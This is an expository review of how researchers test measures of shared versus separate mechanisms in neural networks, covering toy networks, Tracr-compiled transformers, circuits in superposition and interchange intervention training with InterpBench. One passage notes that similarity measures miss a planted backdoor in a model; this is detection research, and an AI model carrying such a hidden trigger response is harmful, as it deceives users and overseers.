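# Testing measures of shared and separate mechanisms on neural networks whose sharing is known

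## What it means for two roles to share a mechanism, and why measures of it need a known answer

An artificial neural network consists of simple numerical units joined by connections, and training sets the strengths of these connections, called weights. One network usually does many jobs. A language model, for example, uses one set of weights to add numbers, translate, and answer as any character its user requests. A *role* is any one of these jobs, whether a task, a persona or a stage of processing. Researchers who study how networks work internally often want to know whether two roles share a mechanism or use separate ones. The answer matters in practice because, if arithmetic and science questions depend on the same weights, an engineer who edits those weights to fix one will probably disrupt the other.

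Nobody can tell whether two roles share a mechanism by reading the weights of a large model, because there are billions of them and no person wrote them. So researchers use indirect measures. They compute how similar two sets of internal activity are, train small classifiers on the activity, or disable parts of the network and see which role is disrupted. A *separation metric* is any measure used to judge whether two roles rely on shared or separate mechanisms. Such a metric always yields a number, but in an ordinary trained model nobody knows the true answer to check it against. One solution is to use a *planted mechanism*, which somebody puts into a network on purpose, knowing where it is and which roles share it. They can then check whether the metric gives the right answer.

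### Mechanisms, circuits and the parts of a transformer

A *mechanism* is the part of a network's computation that causally produces a given behaviour. The stress falls on "causally". Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, take the word from the study of causality, where it means a chain that runs from a cause to its effect, and they call whatever stands in between a mediator. To find out whether some internal quantity z mediates a behaviour, an experimenter forces z to a different value and measures the output again. The size of the change is the indirect effect:

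$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here x is the input and m is a score of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. The variable z has the value z₁ on that input without intervention, and the experimenter sets it to z₂.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives "mechanism" a narrower and more formal meaning. In its causal models, each variable has a function that determines its value from the values of the other variables. Each of these functions is a mechanism, and a "hard" intervention replaces one with a constant, for example by setting a unit to zero. The two meanings are roughly compatible. A mechanism in the broad sense is a chain of these functions, and two roles share it to the extent that both depend causally on the same functions.

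Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a running vector of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information between token positions, and an *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since every head and MLP block reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Because these contributions add up, a component in an early layer can influence any component downstream. A *circuit* is a subset of these components and the connections between them that is enough to produce a behaviour.

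### Shared at which level?

Suppose addition and question answering both depend on the MLP block in layer 12 but use different neurons inside it. They share a mechanism if we count blocks but not if we count neurons, and both answers are correct. The models that Li and Subramani examined have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped heavily in the blocks and hardly at all in the neurons.

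Components such as blocks and heads are coarse units. Mueller and colleagues note that their main advantage is that there are few of them, so even a slow method can cover them all. But each one has many causal roles at once, and knowing that information is somewhere in a layer explains little about how the network uses it.

A single unit, or neuron, holds one number. Units are easy to examine one by one, but many respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain this by *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks on synthetic data, for instance with five features to store in two dimensions, and varied how rarely the features occur. Five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other. If they are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so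 reading one feature by simple projection also picks up cos 72°, or about 0.31, of a neighbour's strength. When features are sparse, this seldom does harm because two neighbours are rarely active together.

How separable such features are depends on the decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats the main theoretical question as how wide a layer must be for the features to be recoverable, and by which decoder. In theoretical models, a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of nonzero features to recover every combination of them. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of features that would account for the activity, can succeed with a width linear in that number. A layer can therefore hold the features of two roles in a form that one metric's decoder separates and another's does not.

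A *direction* in activation space is a weighted sum of units, so it can run across many of them. There are infinitely many directions, which is the catch. Nobody can try them all, and Mueller and colleagues warn that the usual remedy, fitting extra parameters to find the right ones, introduces confounds of its own. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, bring some order into this with three nested definitions:

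- *Unit-level modularity*: the two functions occupy disjoint sets of neurons.
- *Orthogonal modularity*: some rotation of the activation space puts the two functions on disjoint axes.
- *Linear modularity*: some invertible linear map does so, where the map may stretch and shear as well as rotate.

Two directions 60 degrees apart show how the last two definitions differ. A rotation preserves angles, so it cannot align them with two perpendicular axes, but a shear can. Unrestricted shearing would make the test far too easy, because it can make any two directions perpendicular unless they are exactly parallel. Saha and colleagues therefore cap the map's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. The cap determines how nearly parallel two directions can be and still count as separate.

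They also rightly distinguish modularity from superposition. Superposition concerns how features share dimensions, while modularity concerns whether an experimenter can disrupt one computation without disrupting the other. A dense rotation can spread two independent computations across every neuron in a layer without making either depend on the other.

Counting shared weights gives yet another result, because a unit that responds to either of two inputs has a separate incoming weight for each. Two roles may therefore enter the unit by different connections and leave it by the same ones. Besides physical parts of the network, two roles can share an abstract variable, which is a quantity in somebody's description of the algorithm, such as the digit to carry in an addition. Geiger and colleagues observe that networks typically spread such quantities over overlapping sets of neurons. Earlier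 theory of causal abstraction could not represent this, and much of their work extends the theory to do so. Two roles that both compute a carry share that variable even if the network stores the carry in different neurons for each.

A benchmark for separation metrics must first state the level at which it counts mechanisms as separate, such as neurons or whole blocks. Two mechanisms planted in different neurons of one MLP block are shared at the block level, so a block-level metric that reports sharing should not be marked wrong. The benchmark must also state the layer, since two roles can use separate mechanisms in earlier layers and a shared one in later layers.

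### Three units, four ways to share

A made-up network, small enough to check by hand, illustrates the levels. The input x is +1 or −1, equally often. A role tag r is +1 when the network performs role P and −1 when it performs role Q. The correct output in both roles is x. The hidden layer has three units with activity h = (h₁, h₂, h₃), and the output is the sign of either h₁ or h₁ + h₂. An output of sign(0) counts as a failure.

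| Version | h in role P | h in role Q | Output | Units that carry x | Directions that carry x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Shared unit | (x, 0, r) | (x, 0, r) | sign(h₁) | same | same |
| (b) Separate units | (x, 0, r) | (0, x, r) | sign(h₁ + h₂) | different | different |
| (c) Separate directions | (x/√2, x/√2, r) | (x/√2, −x/√2, r) | sign(h₁) | same | different |
| (d) Duplicated unit | (x, x, r) | (x, x, r) | sign(h₁ + h₂) | same, in two copies | same |

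All four versions give the right output on every input, so no amount of testing the behaviour from outside will tell them apart.

The separate-directions version (c) is the separate-units version (b) turned by 45 degrees, with one axis flipped. This doesn't change what the network computes. The old sum h₁ + h₂ becomes √2 times the new h₁, which is why the output rule in (c) needs only the first unit. In the terms of Saha and colleagues, (b) is modular at the unit level and (c) only at the orthogonal level. In (c), a direction serves P alone, but no single unit does. The duplicated version (d) can mislead in a different way. Either copy of x is enough for the right output, so knocking out one unit at a time harms neither role.

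In (b), P and Q have separate machinery only in the hidden layer. After that, both roles pass through the same final sum and the same sign function. At a more abstract level, a description with a single variable, "the stored value of x", fits both roles in all four versions. At that level even (b) has shared mechanisms, though it seems odd to describe it that way.

The shared-unit version (a) deserves the most attention because it is the easiest to misread. It contains a *blended representation*, an internal state in which two roles use the same units or directions although an observer can still tell the roles apart. In role P the hidden layer is always at (1, 0, 1) or (−1, 0, 1), and in role Q it is at (1, 0, −1) or (−1, 0, −1). The third unit tags the role but never affects the output, which depends only on the first unit in both roles. Because the plane h₃ = 0 separates the roles, a classifier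 trained to distinguish P from Q will get 100% accuracy, and a researcher may well conclude from this, wrongly, that the network keeps the roles apart.

In a language model, nearly anything could act as such a tag, including the wording of the instructions, the language of the prompt, or the format of the expected answer. Two roles will therefore almost certainly look different inside the model, and this difference is very weak evidence that they run on different mechanisms.

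### Similarity, probing and ablation

Separation metrics come in three families. *Similarity scores* compare two whole sets of activations or weights and return a single number for how alike they are. The best known is probably CKA (centred kernel alignment), which ignores rotation. Scores that use activations can depend heavily on which inputs the researcher chooses. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) tests a planted change in which a model learns a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. Existing similarity measures miss the backdoor when given only clean data or the weights. The paper's own weight-based score detects it and identifies the class under attack, but requires networks with special activation functions. The paper compares two models rather than two roles in one model, but the choice of inputs can matter in both cases.

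*Probing* means training a simple classifier, the *probe*, to recover some property from a network's activations. To compare roles, researchers train the probe on one role and test it on another, and they call its accuracy on the second role *cross-role transfer*. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports transfer for every pairing of its tasks, along with the cosine similarity between the probes, so its measurement is at the level of directions. Mueller and colleagues state the standing objection to probing methods, which is that they produce many false positives because a unit can correlate with a concept without having any part in how the network uses that concept. The tag in version (a) is a nearly pure example of this problem.

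In *ablation*, the experimenter removes or overwrites part of a network's activity or weights and records which behaviour disappears. Experimenters hope for a *double dissociation*, in which one ablation impairs only role A and another impairs only role B. Saha and colleagues describe this as neuroscience's gold standard for modularity. Ablation is a causal test, as the definition of a mechanism requires. But it has a known weakness. Mueller and colleagues mention that after one attention head is ablated, others sometimes compensate.

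### Disagreement without a referee

The families disagree with each other in practice, and so do methods within a family, which makes the lack of a known answer more of a worry.

Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, among them addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, with two automated methods that estimate how much each component matters to the output. For each input, the researchers kept the top 10% of components. They then measured overlap as IoU (intersection over union), the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The choice of method made a bigger difference than the choice of task. Circuits that the two methods produced for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one of the methods produced for two different tasks.

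Two methods can return circuits with no unit in common and both be right. In the duplicated version (d) of the three-unit network, for example, the first unit alone suffices for the behaviour, and so does the second. One or both methods could also be wrong. We can't tell which from the models that Li and Subramani studied, because nobody knows what circuits those models contain.

The same difficulty arises when one method is applied to two sizes of model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two language tasks, one that requires the model to name the right person at the end of a sentence and one that requires it to name the colour of an object. In a preliminary analysis, they listed the ten most important attention heads for each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL, a bigger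 model of the same family. The bigger model may really process the tasks separately, or the cutoff at ten may have excluded heads that the tasks share. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria for counting a component as part of a circuit are not well defined, and they do not claim to have solved the problem of measuring circuit similarity exactly.

Some researchers check measures of sharing against a separate quantity, such as how well the model generalises. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) follows pairs of related tasks during training with two measures, one comparing attention patterns and the other comparing which heads matter under ablation. Both measures tracked generalisation for pairs of arithmetic tasks, but only the ablation measure did so for pairs of string tasks. The paper takes this as a sign that shared use of heads reflects functional similarity better than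 raw attention does. That reading is reasonable, and the check is better than none, but it assumes that good generalisation goes with shared heads, which is close to what the measure should establish.

### The microprocessor as a patient

Neuroscientists have the same problem in a worse form, and they made the best-known attempt to address it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, as if it were a brain. Another team had already photographed the chip, reconstructed its wiring and written a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that could run classic video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours. Engineers understand such a chip at every level, from single transistors to the modules that add numbers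 and hold data, so Jonas and Kording could compare each result with the truth.

Their lesion experiment is an ablation study in which the three roles are three games. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped exactly one. Disabling any of the rest, a little under half, made no difference.

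Each transistor is part of some simple function, such as an adder, and none is specific to a game. A game survives the loss of a transistor if it can start without that function. A researcher looking for specialised parts would still focus on the 186. If one lesion stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, the pair makes a double dissociation, which suggests that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". They also expected that the pattern would not carry over to other games.

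The measurement correctly showed that Donkey Kong needed that transistor to draw its first frame and the other games did not. The error was to infer that a part belongs to a role because only that role needed it under the conditions tested. This error is easy to see on a chip whose workings are known, but in a brain or a language model the same inference looks like a discovery. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned much more from lesions if they had controlled the code the chip was running, for instance by having it repeat one arithmetic operation at every step. This is a reason to choose the tasks as carefully as the metric.

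The other methods did little better. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as neurons in visual cortex are tuned to features of an image, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed was directly involved in pixel brightness. A statistical method for inferring which regions drive others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, but it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. An analysis that reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components detected the chip's clock and read-write signal, which are real but explain little about how the chip processes information. Only the known wiring made it possible to tell which results were correct, wrong or trivial, and Jonas and Kording concluded that methods should pass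 a test on engineered systems before anyone relies on them for brains.

As they admit, a chip is not a brain, and a method that fails on one could work on the other. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes artificial networks as a closer stand-in for the brain. They learn their weights instead of having them designed, they share basic properties with real neural circuits, and an experimenter can observe and alter every unit. The gap is narrower still for separation metrics, which are both tested on and intended for artificial networks.

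Lindsay, however, prefers networks whose workings nobody knows. She argues that analysts who know the correct answer in advance may steer towards it without noticing and then credit the method. People also plant mechanisms they can understand, so methods that do well on planted mechanisms may be methods for finding tidy mechanisms of the kind people already expect. She would rather use a tool to produce a hypothesis about a trained network and then test it with further experiments.

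Steering is less of a worry here than in neuroscience generally, because a separation metric is a fixed procedure that produces a number, and someone who doesn't know which network is which can run it. Lindsay's alternative is also circular when the hypothesis is about sharing. The natural follow-up experiment for "these two roles share a mechanism" is an ablation, and whether ablations can reliably show sharing is part of what is in dispute. Her point about tidy mechanisms is harder to answer. A metric could handle (a) and (b), the two most obvious arrangements, correctly and still fail on trained networks, which may be arranged differently. The only real defence is to plant less tidy mechanisms too, such as rotated ones like (c) and redundant ones like (d), and to include some networks that learned part of their own solution.

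## Building the answer in by compiling or writing the weights by hand

The surest way to build a mechanism into a network is to set the weights without training. Choosing a transformer's weights one by one would be tedious, so researchers either write a short program and compile it into weights, or derive a formula that gives every weight.

### RASP, a language for transformer computations

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose instructions correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. A RASP variable is a sequence with one value per token position. RASP has two built-in variables, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (the positions, numbered from 0).

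An elementwise step computes a new value at each position from values already at that position, as an MLP block does. Moving information between positions takes two instructions. `select` compares two sequences and records which positions each position may read from. `aggregate` then averages a third sequence over the selected positions. The pair does the work of one attention head. For example, this program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

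```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second lets each position read from itself and everything before it, and the third returns the averages 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

A RASP program implies the minimum number of layers and the maximum number of heads that a transformer needs to run it. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several of their tasks and found that the programs helped predict how many heads and layers the trained networks needed. This is mild evidence that RASP describes something transformers do, though a network can have the predicted number of heads and layers and still compute the answer differently.

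### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. The compiler first traces the program into a graph with one node per operation. It then computes which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. Next it translates each node into an attention head or an MLP block, assigns these to layers, lays out the residual stream, and fills in the weight matrices.

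If x is the residual stream, with one row per position, an attention head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x W_{QK} x^{T}), \qquad \text{output} = A\, x\, W_{OV}$$

The `select` instruction fixes W_QK, which determines where each position reads from. The `aggregate` instruction fixes W_OV, which determines what the head reads there and where it writes the result. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by a large factor, 100 by default, so that after the softmax each of k selected positions has a weight very close to 1/k and the rest have almost none. The weighted sum is then the average that the program specifies. Softmax weights sum to 1 even if the program selects no positions, so every input starts with a special token that receives the attention in that case.

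Elementwise steps become MLP blocks. For categorical variables, which take one of a list of values, the block is a lookup table, with an entry for every pair of values if there are two inputs. For numerical variables, the block approximates the function with straight-line pieces.

Each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others and reserved for it in every layer. A categorical variable takes one dimension per possible value, and a numerical variable takes one dimension. The compiled version of the program above has a 14-dimensional stream, with twelve dimensions for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

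### One variable or two copies of it

A made-up program can show how to plant sharing or separation with such a compiler. The input is a role token, P or Q, followed by one of the letters a, b and c. In role P the network should output the next letter in the alphabet, and in role Q the previous one, with c and a counting as neighbours. Both roles must first fetch the letter:

```
role     = the token at position 0
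letter   = the token at position 1
p_result = the letter after `letter` if role is P, otherwise "-"
q_result = the letter before `letter` if role is Q, otherwise "-"
output   = whichever result is not "-"
```

For the separate version, the programmer defines `letter` twice, as `letter_p` and `letter_q`, and uses one in each branch. Under Tracr's rules, the two programs should compile to the following parts.

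| | One shared variable | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | `role`, `letter` | `role`, `letter_p`, `letter_q` |
| MLP lookups | `p_result`, `q_result`, `output` | `p_result`, `q_result`, `output` |
| Subspaces beyond the input, with dimensions | `role` 5, `letter` 5, `p_result` 4, `q_result` 4, `output` 4 | `role` 5, `letter_p` 5, `letter_q` 5, `p_result` 4, `q_result` 4, `output` 4 |
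| Dimensions beyond the input | 22 | 27 |

The variables copied from the input take five dimensions because the compiler allows for any of the five tokens in the vocabulary. The compiler puts all the heads in one attention layer and the lookups for `p_result` and `q_result` in one MLP layer, where they occupy different neurons. Counting whole layers therefore shows no difference between the two programs.

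This only works if the compiler keeps the copies separate. Many compilers for ordinary programming languages merge expressions that compute the same thing, which here would destroy the planted separation. DeepMind's *Tracr* does not merge them. While building the graph, its source code looks up each expression by its label and creates a node only if that label is new. Two definitions with different labels therefore yield two nodes even if they are otherwise identical, because the code never compares what they compute. Defining the letter once and passing the same object to both branches would be a mistake, because it yields only one node, one head and one subspace.

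The compiler could also duplicate a step that the programmer meant the branches to share. Lindner and colleagues mention that Tracr combines consecutive elementwise steps into one. If the shared variable were itself an elementwise step, such as "is this token a vowel?", and each branch applied another elementwise step to it, Tracr could fold the shared step into each branch, leaving two copies in the network. This doesn't happen in the example above because a head, not an elementwise step, produces the letter.

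Even when the compiler makes no errors, setting a variable to zero, a common form of ablation, can make the two-copy network's separate mechanisms look shared. Both letter heads run on every input, so `letter_q` also holds the letter in role P. A probe will find it there, although which letter it holds has no effect on the answer. Setting `letter_q` to zero in role P makes P fail because the lookup for `q_result` has no entry for a missing letter. It writes nothing instead of "-", and the final lookup receives half a pair. Replacing `letter_q` with its value from a different input leaves P intact, as expected for separate mechanisms.

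### An easy case for most metrics

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Their variables are orthogonal and line up with individual units of the residual stream, and most of their weights are zero. So even a metric that only counts shared units will get the two-copy program right. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the stream, which would turn the planted variables into separate directions like those in version (c) of the three-unit network, but they would still be orthogonal.

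RASP also cannot express some things. Its attention patterns are all-or-nothing, whereas circuits in language models often slightly raise or lower the probability of some tokens. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that a method could depend on features that real models have and compiled ones lack. So a failure on a compiled network isn't conclusive either, though I would expect the metric's developer to explain it.

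Another problem is that a benchmark needs many programs, and somebody has to write each one. *TracrBench* (2024) tried to automate this by having large language models write the RASP code. The models did well only on simple programs, and their performance fell quickly as the programs got harder. The paper attributes this partly to how little Tracr code exists to learn from. The resulting benchmark has 121 compiled transformers. The paper recommends it for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because it is small and its weights are very different from trained weights in sparsity and in rank (the number of independent directions that a weight matrix acts on).

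A RASP program usually does one job, so a set like this does not come with pairs of roles. To test a separation metric, somebody would have to join two programs under a role token, as in the letter example. Researchers have mostly used compiled models for other purposes so far. For example, Lindner and colleagues mention that compiled models have been used to evaluate a method for finding circuits automatically. They say compiled models could also be used to test probes, but they do not run that test.

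### Compressing the residual stream

Tracr's compression experiment makes the networks less tidy and keeps the program. Lindner and colleagues took a compiled model and inserted a single matrix W between its layers and a smaller residual stream. Every layer writes to the stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W. They froze all the other weights and trained only W, with the loss

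$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \left(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\right)^2$$

The first term penalises wrong final outputs. The second compares the output h_i of each layer i in the original model with the corresponding output in the compressed model, which pushes the compressed model to reach the answer by the same steps.

Lindner and colleagues could compress the fraction-counting model from 14 dimensions to 6 and it still did the task almost as well, but its performance dropped below 6. They inspected W at 8 dimensions and found that the most important variables, including `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly kept their own dimensions. The dimensions for the tokens a, b and c had vanished, since the task only requires recognising "x". The position numbers overlapped, which does little harm because a token has only one position. Principal component analysis, a standard way to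 reduce dimensions, did not select for what the task needs.

This is close to what a test of blended representations requires. The experimenter can adjust the overlap by choosing how tightly to compress the residual stream, while the heads and lookup tables stay as the compiler wrote them. Two roles can therefore use separate heads and separate lookups but store their variables in overlapping directions. A metric that reports sharing for such a pair is wrong, because the roles share storage but not a mechanism. A useful control would be to compress the shared program in the same way, since otherwise a metric that always returned "separate" could score well.

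However, compression can also make the built-in answer inaccurate. Lindner and colleagues compressed a second model, which sorts a sequence of distinct numbers. The compressed model reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original. The discrepancy came from the variable for each token's target position. The compiler had given this variable one dimension per position, but the compressed model seemed to encode it as a single number. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's annotations are no longer an exact ground truth, even though only one matrix was free to change.

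Compression could also merge two variables that were planted as separate. In the fraction model, `is_x` and the input dimension for "x" ended up sharing part of their space, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. `letter_p` and `letter_q` carry exactly the same information, so W could map both onto one set of directions and rescale them without increasing either term of the loss. Both branches would then read a single stored letter, although separate heads would still write it. After compression, the experimenter has to check the angle between the two subspaces and confirm that changing one copy leaves the other unchanged. If the copies have merged, the answer key must change to "separate heads, shared variable".

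### Packing many circuits into the same neurons

Compression makes variables overlap in the residual stream, but each lookup table still has neurons to itself. Some theoretical work makes the computations share neurons too. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, did this for Boolean circuits, which consist of simple logic gates. With layers that correct errors, a network of width n can emulate a circuit of width about n^1.5. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, generalised the framework from logic gates to small neural networks. They later added a note that some of the mathematics was wrong, but that the main conclusions did not change much. Errors in the network's computation grew too fast from layer to layer, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) gives a corrected construction.

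It starts with T small circuits, each an MLP with d neurons per layer, and one large MLP with D neurons per layer. D is smaller than Td, so the circuits cannot all have neurons of their own. At most z of them are active on any input. The large network's weights in layer l are

$$W^l = \sum_t E_t^l \, w_t^l \, U_t^{l-1}$$

For circuit t, the matrix U reads the circuit's activity from the previous layer of the large network, w applies the circuit's own weights, and E writes the result into the neurons assigned to that circuit. Each circuit neuron is assigned S neurons in the large network, which all carry the same value, and U averages them. Two neurons of the same circuit never share a large-network neuron, and two neurons from different circuits share at most one. Interference from any one other circuit therefore shifts the average by at most 1/S of that circuit's signal. The construction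 reshuffles the assignment in every layer because the same circuits would otherwise keep interfering with each other.

Three kinds of error arise:

- *Overlap error.* Active circuits leak into others through the neurons they have in common. Its typical size is √(zd/D).
- *Propagation error.* Errors from one layer pass through the weights into the next. An idle circuit has no activity, but its weights are still in the network, so all T circuits contribute. In active circuits this error has a typical size of √((l−1)zTd²/D²) from the second layer on, and it is the largest of the three.
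- *ReLU error.* Noise can push a neuron across the threshold at which it switches on. The estimates for the other two errors already cover this.

The noise leaks from active circuits into idle ones and comes back a layer later. To limit this, the construction requires idle circuits to tolerate small disturbances, so that neurons used only by idle circuits stay at zero and pass nothing on. Without such suppression, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits outnumber the available neurons. The worst of the noise therefore never appears in a toy model with a single layer of computation, so a benchmark of this kind needs at least two layers.

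If even the worst-case error is to stay below the signal, the number of circuits that fit is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

The circuits together cannot have more parameters than the network that holds them, and each circuit has about d² weights per layer while the network has D². Only storing features takes far less capacity, and the number of features that fit grows exponentially with D.

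In networks of practical size, the gain from superposition is smaller than the formula suggests. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the framework by writing the weights of an MLP that rotates many two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment under the post, the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit and D is the width of the network. A network 100 times as wide as a circuit can then hold 40 circuits, fewer than the 100 that would fit if each had its own neurons. At 300 times the width, it can hold 360 circuits, compared with 300 on separate neurons. For circuits four neurons wide, that requires layers of 1,200 neurons, which is still small enough for a benchmark.

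Such a network would be a demanding test, especially for ablation. With the 360 circuits and S = 5, each circuit neuron shares a single large neuron with each of about 30 other circuits. Knocking out all five of its large neurons destroys that part of the target circuit and also removes a fifth of the corresponding signal in the 30 others. The circuits are independent by design, so the right answer is "separate" despite this wider damage. A metric needs a threshold for how much collateral damage counts as sharing, and here an experimenter can calculate the expected damage. The test is easier for overlap scores such as IoU, because any two circuits have few or no neurons in common.

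Planting a shared mechanism is harder in this framework because the error calculation assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated and that no circuit takes another's output as its input. *Circuits in Superposition 2* says that similar circuits could reuse machinery, but that their errors may then add up systematically instead of cancelling. Two roles can run the same circuit, but a more complex arrangement, such as two circuits that feed the same third circuit, would need a new error calculation or a direct check on the finished network.

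These networks are also sparse. *Compressed Computation* (2025) observes that hand-made constructions for computing in superposition generally rely on sparse weights to limit interference. In the construction discussed here, neurons also fire much more rarely than in GPT-2, where roughly 20% of MLP neurons are active at a time. *Circuits in Superposition 2* considers this difference an artefact of the set-up. However, it tentatively predicts that circuits in trained networks use only small subsets of the neurons, because every connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. The evidence for this is thin so far. In preliminary experiments, toy networks connected their circuits sparsely only when trained with noisy inputs. If the prediction holds, planting sparse circuits is less artificial than it looks.

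## Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

Compiled weights are artificially tidy. An experimenter can instead train a randomly initialised transformer by gradient descent, adding a penalty whenever it departs from a chosen circuit. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network. But training only approximates the chosen circuit, so the experimenter has to check that the network actually implements it.

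### Swapping activations during training

The basic method is *interchange intervention training* (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2022. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, build on it. IIT involves two models. The high-level model is a program with named variables, such as a compiled Tracr network, and the low-level model is the transformer in training. A map Π assigns each high-level variable V to one or more components of the transformer. A training step goes as follows:

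1. Draw two inputs, a base b and a source s, and pick a high-level variable V.
2. Run the high-level model on b, but give V the value it has on s. Record the output.
3. Run the transformer on b, but overwrite the components Π(V) with the activations they have on s.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to bring its output closer to the recorded one.

Steps 2 and 3 are both interchange interventions, written IntInv, and the loss compares their results:

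$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

In the letter program from the previous section, role P outputs the next letter of a, b, c and role Q the previous one. In this example, the map assigns the shared variable `letter` to head 1. The base is "P, a", with the answer b, and the source is "Q, b", with the answer a. Given the base's role and the source's letter, the high-level model outputs c, so the transformer should also output c when head 1's activation is replaced with its activation from the source. If head 1 carried nothing useful, the output would stay at b. If it carried the role as well as the letter, the output would be a.

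To plant separate mechanisms, the experimenter assigns `letter_p` to head 1 and `letter_q` to head 2. Swapping `letter_q` never changes the high-level model's answer in role P, so the loss penalises the transformer if head 2 affects its answer in that role. If a base input in role P can be paired with a source input in role Q, head 1 must carry the letter in role Q too, even though nothing uses it there. Head 1 need not do this if both inputs always have the same role. A probe for the unused copy could therefore succeed on a network trained with mixed-role pairs and fail on one trained only with same-role pairs, although both networks keep the roles separate.

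### A penalty for the rest of the network

IIT never intervenes on components that the map leaves out, so they can end up affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds the outputs of three nodes. The first node is the only one meant to be in the circuit, and it computes 3x + 2. The other two compute x and −x. The network's output is correct, and it stays correct when the experimenter swaps the first node, because the other two cancel. Swapping only the second node, which is outside the circuit, makes the output wrong.

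Such leaks would spoil a test of separation metrics. Two roles assigned to separate heads might both use a third head that is missing from the map. The answer key would list the roles as separate, so a metric would score lower for correctly detecting the third head.

*Strict interchange intervention training* (SIIT) adds a loss term to prevent this. If y is the correct answer for the base and U is a component outside the circuit, the two terms besides the IIT loss are

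$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \text{Loss}\big(y,\ M^L(b)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \text{Loss}\big(y,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, U)\big)$$

The behaviour loss trains the network to do the task when nobody intervenes. The strictness loss penalises the network if swapping an unused component makes its answer wrong. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks on the same tasks with and without the strictness loss, only those trained with it had a clear gap between components inside and outside the circuit.

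An unused component can still contribute a constant, because replacing a constant with the same constant changes nothing. Its contribution may also vary on inputs unlike the training data.

### InterpBench

The latest version of InterpBench contains 86 transformers trained with SIIT. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of the circuit that other researchers had proposed for how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name. Gupta and colleagues evaluated this model and 16 of the Tracr-based ones in detail and added the other 69 later.

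Tracr networks usually have one or two heads per layer. The trained versions have up to four, which leaves some heads outside the circuit. The map assigns each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each compiled MLP block to the MLP block in the same layer. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card.

Two scores measure whether the training worked. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the percentage of swaps inside the circuit after which the transformer and the high-level model agree. *Strict interchange intervention accuracy* (SIIA) is the percentage of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until both scores reached 100% on validation data. The later models come very close to 100%, and one that counts how often each token occurs has an IIA of 99.92% and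 an SIIA of 99.62%.

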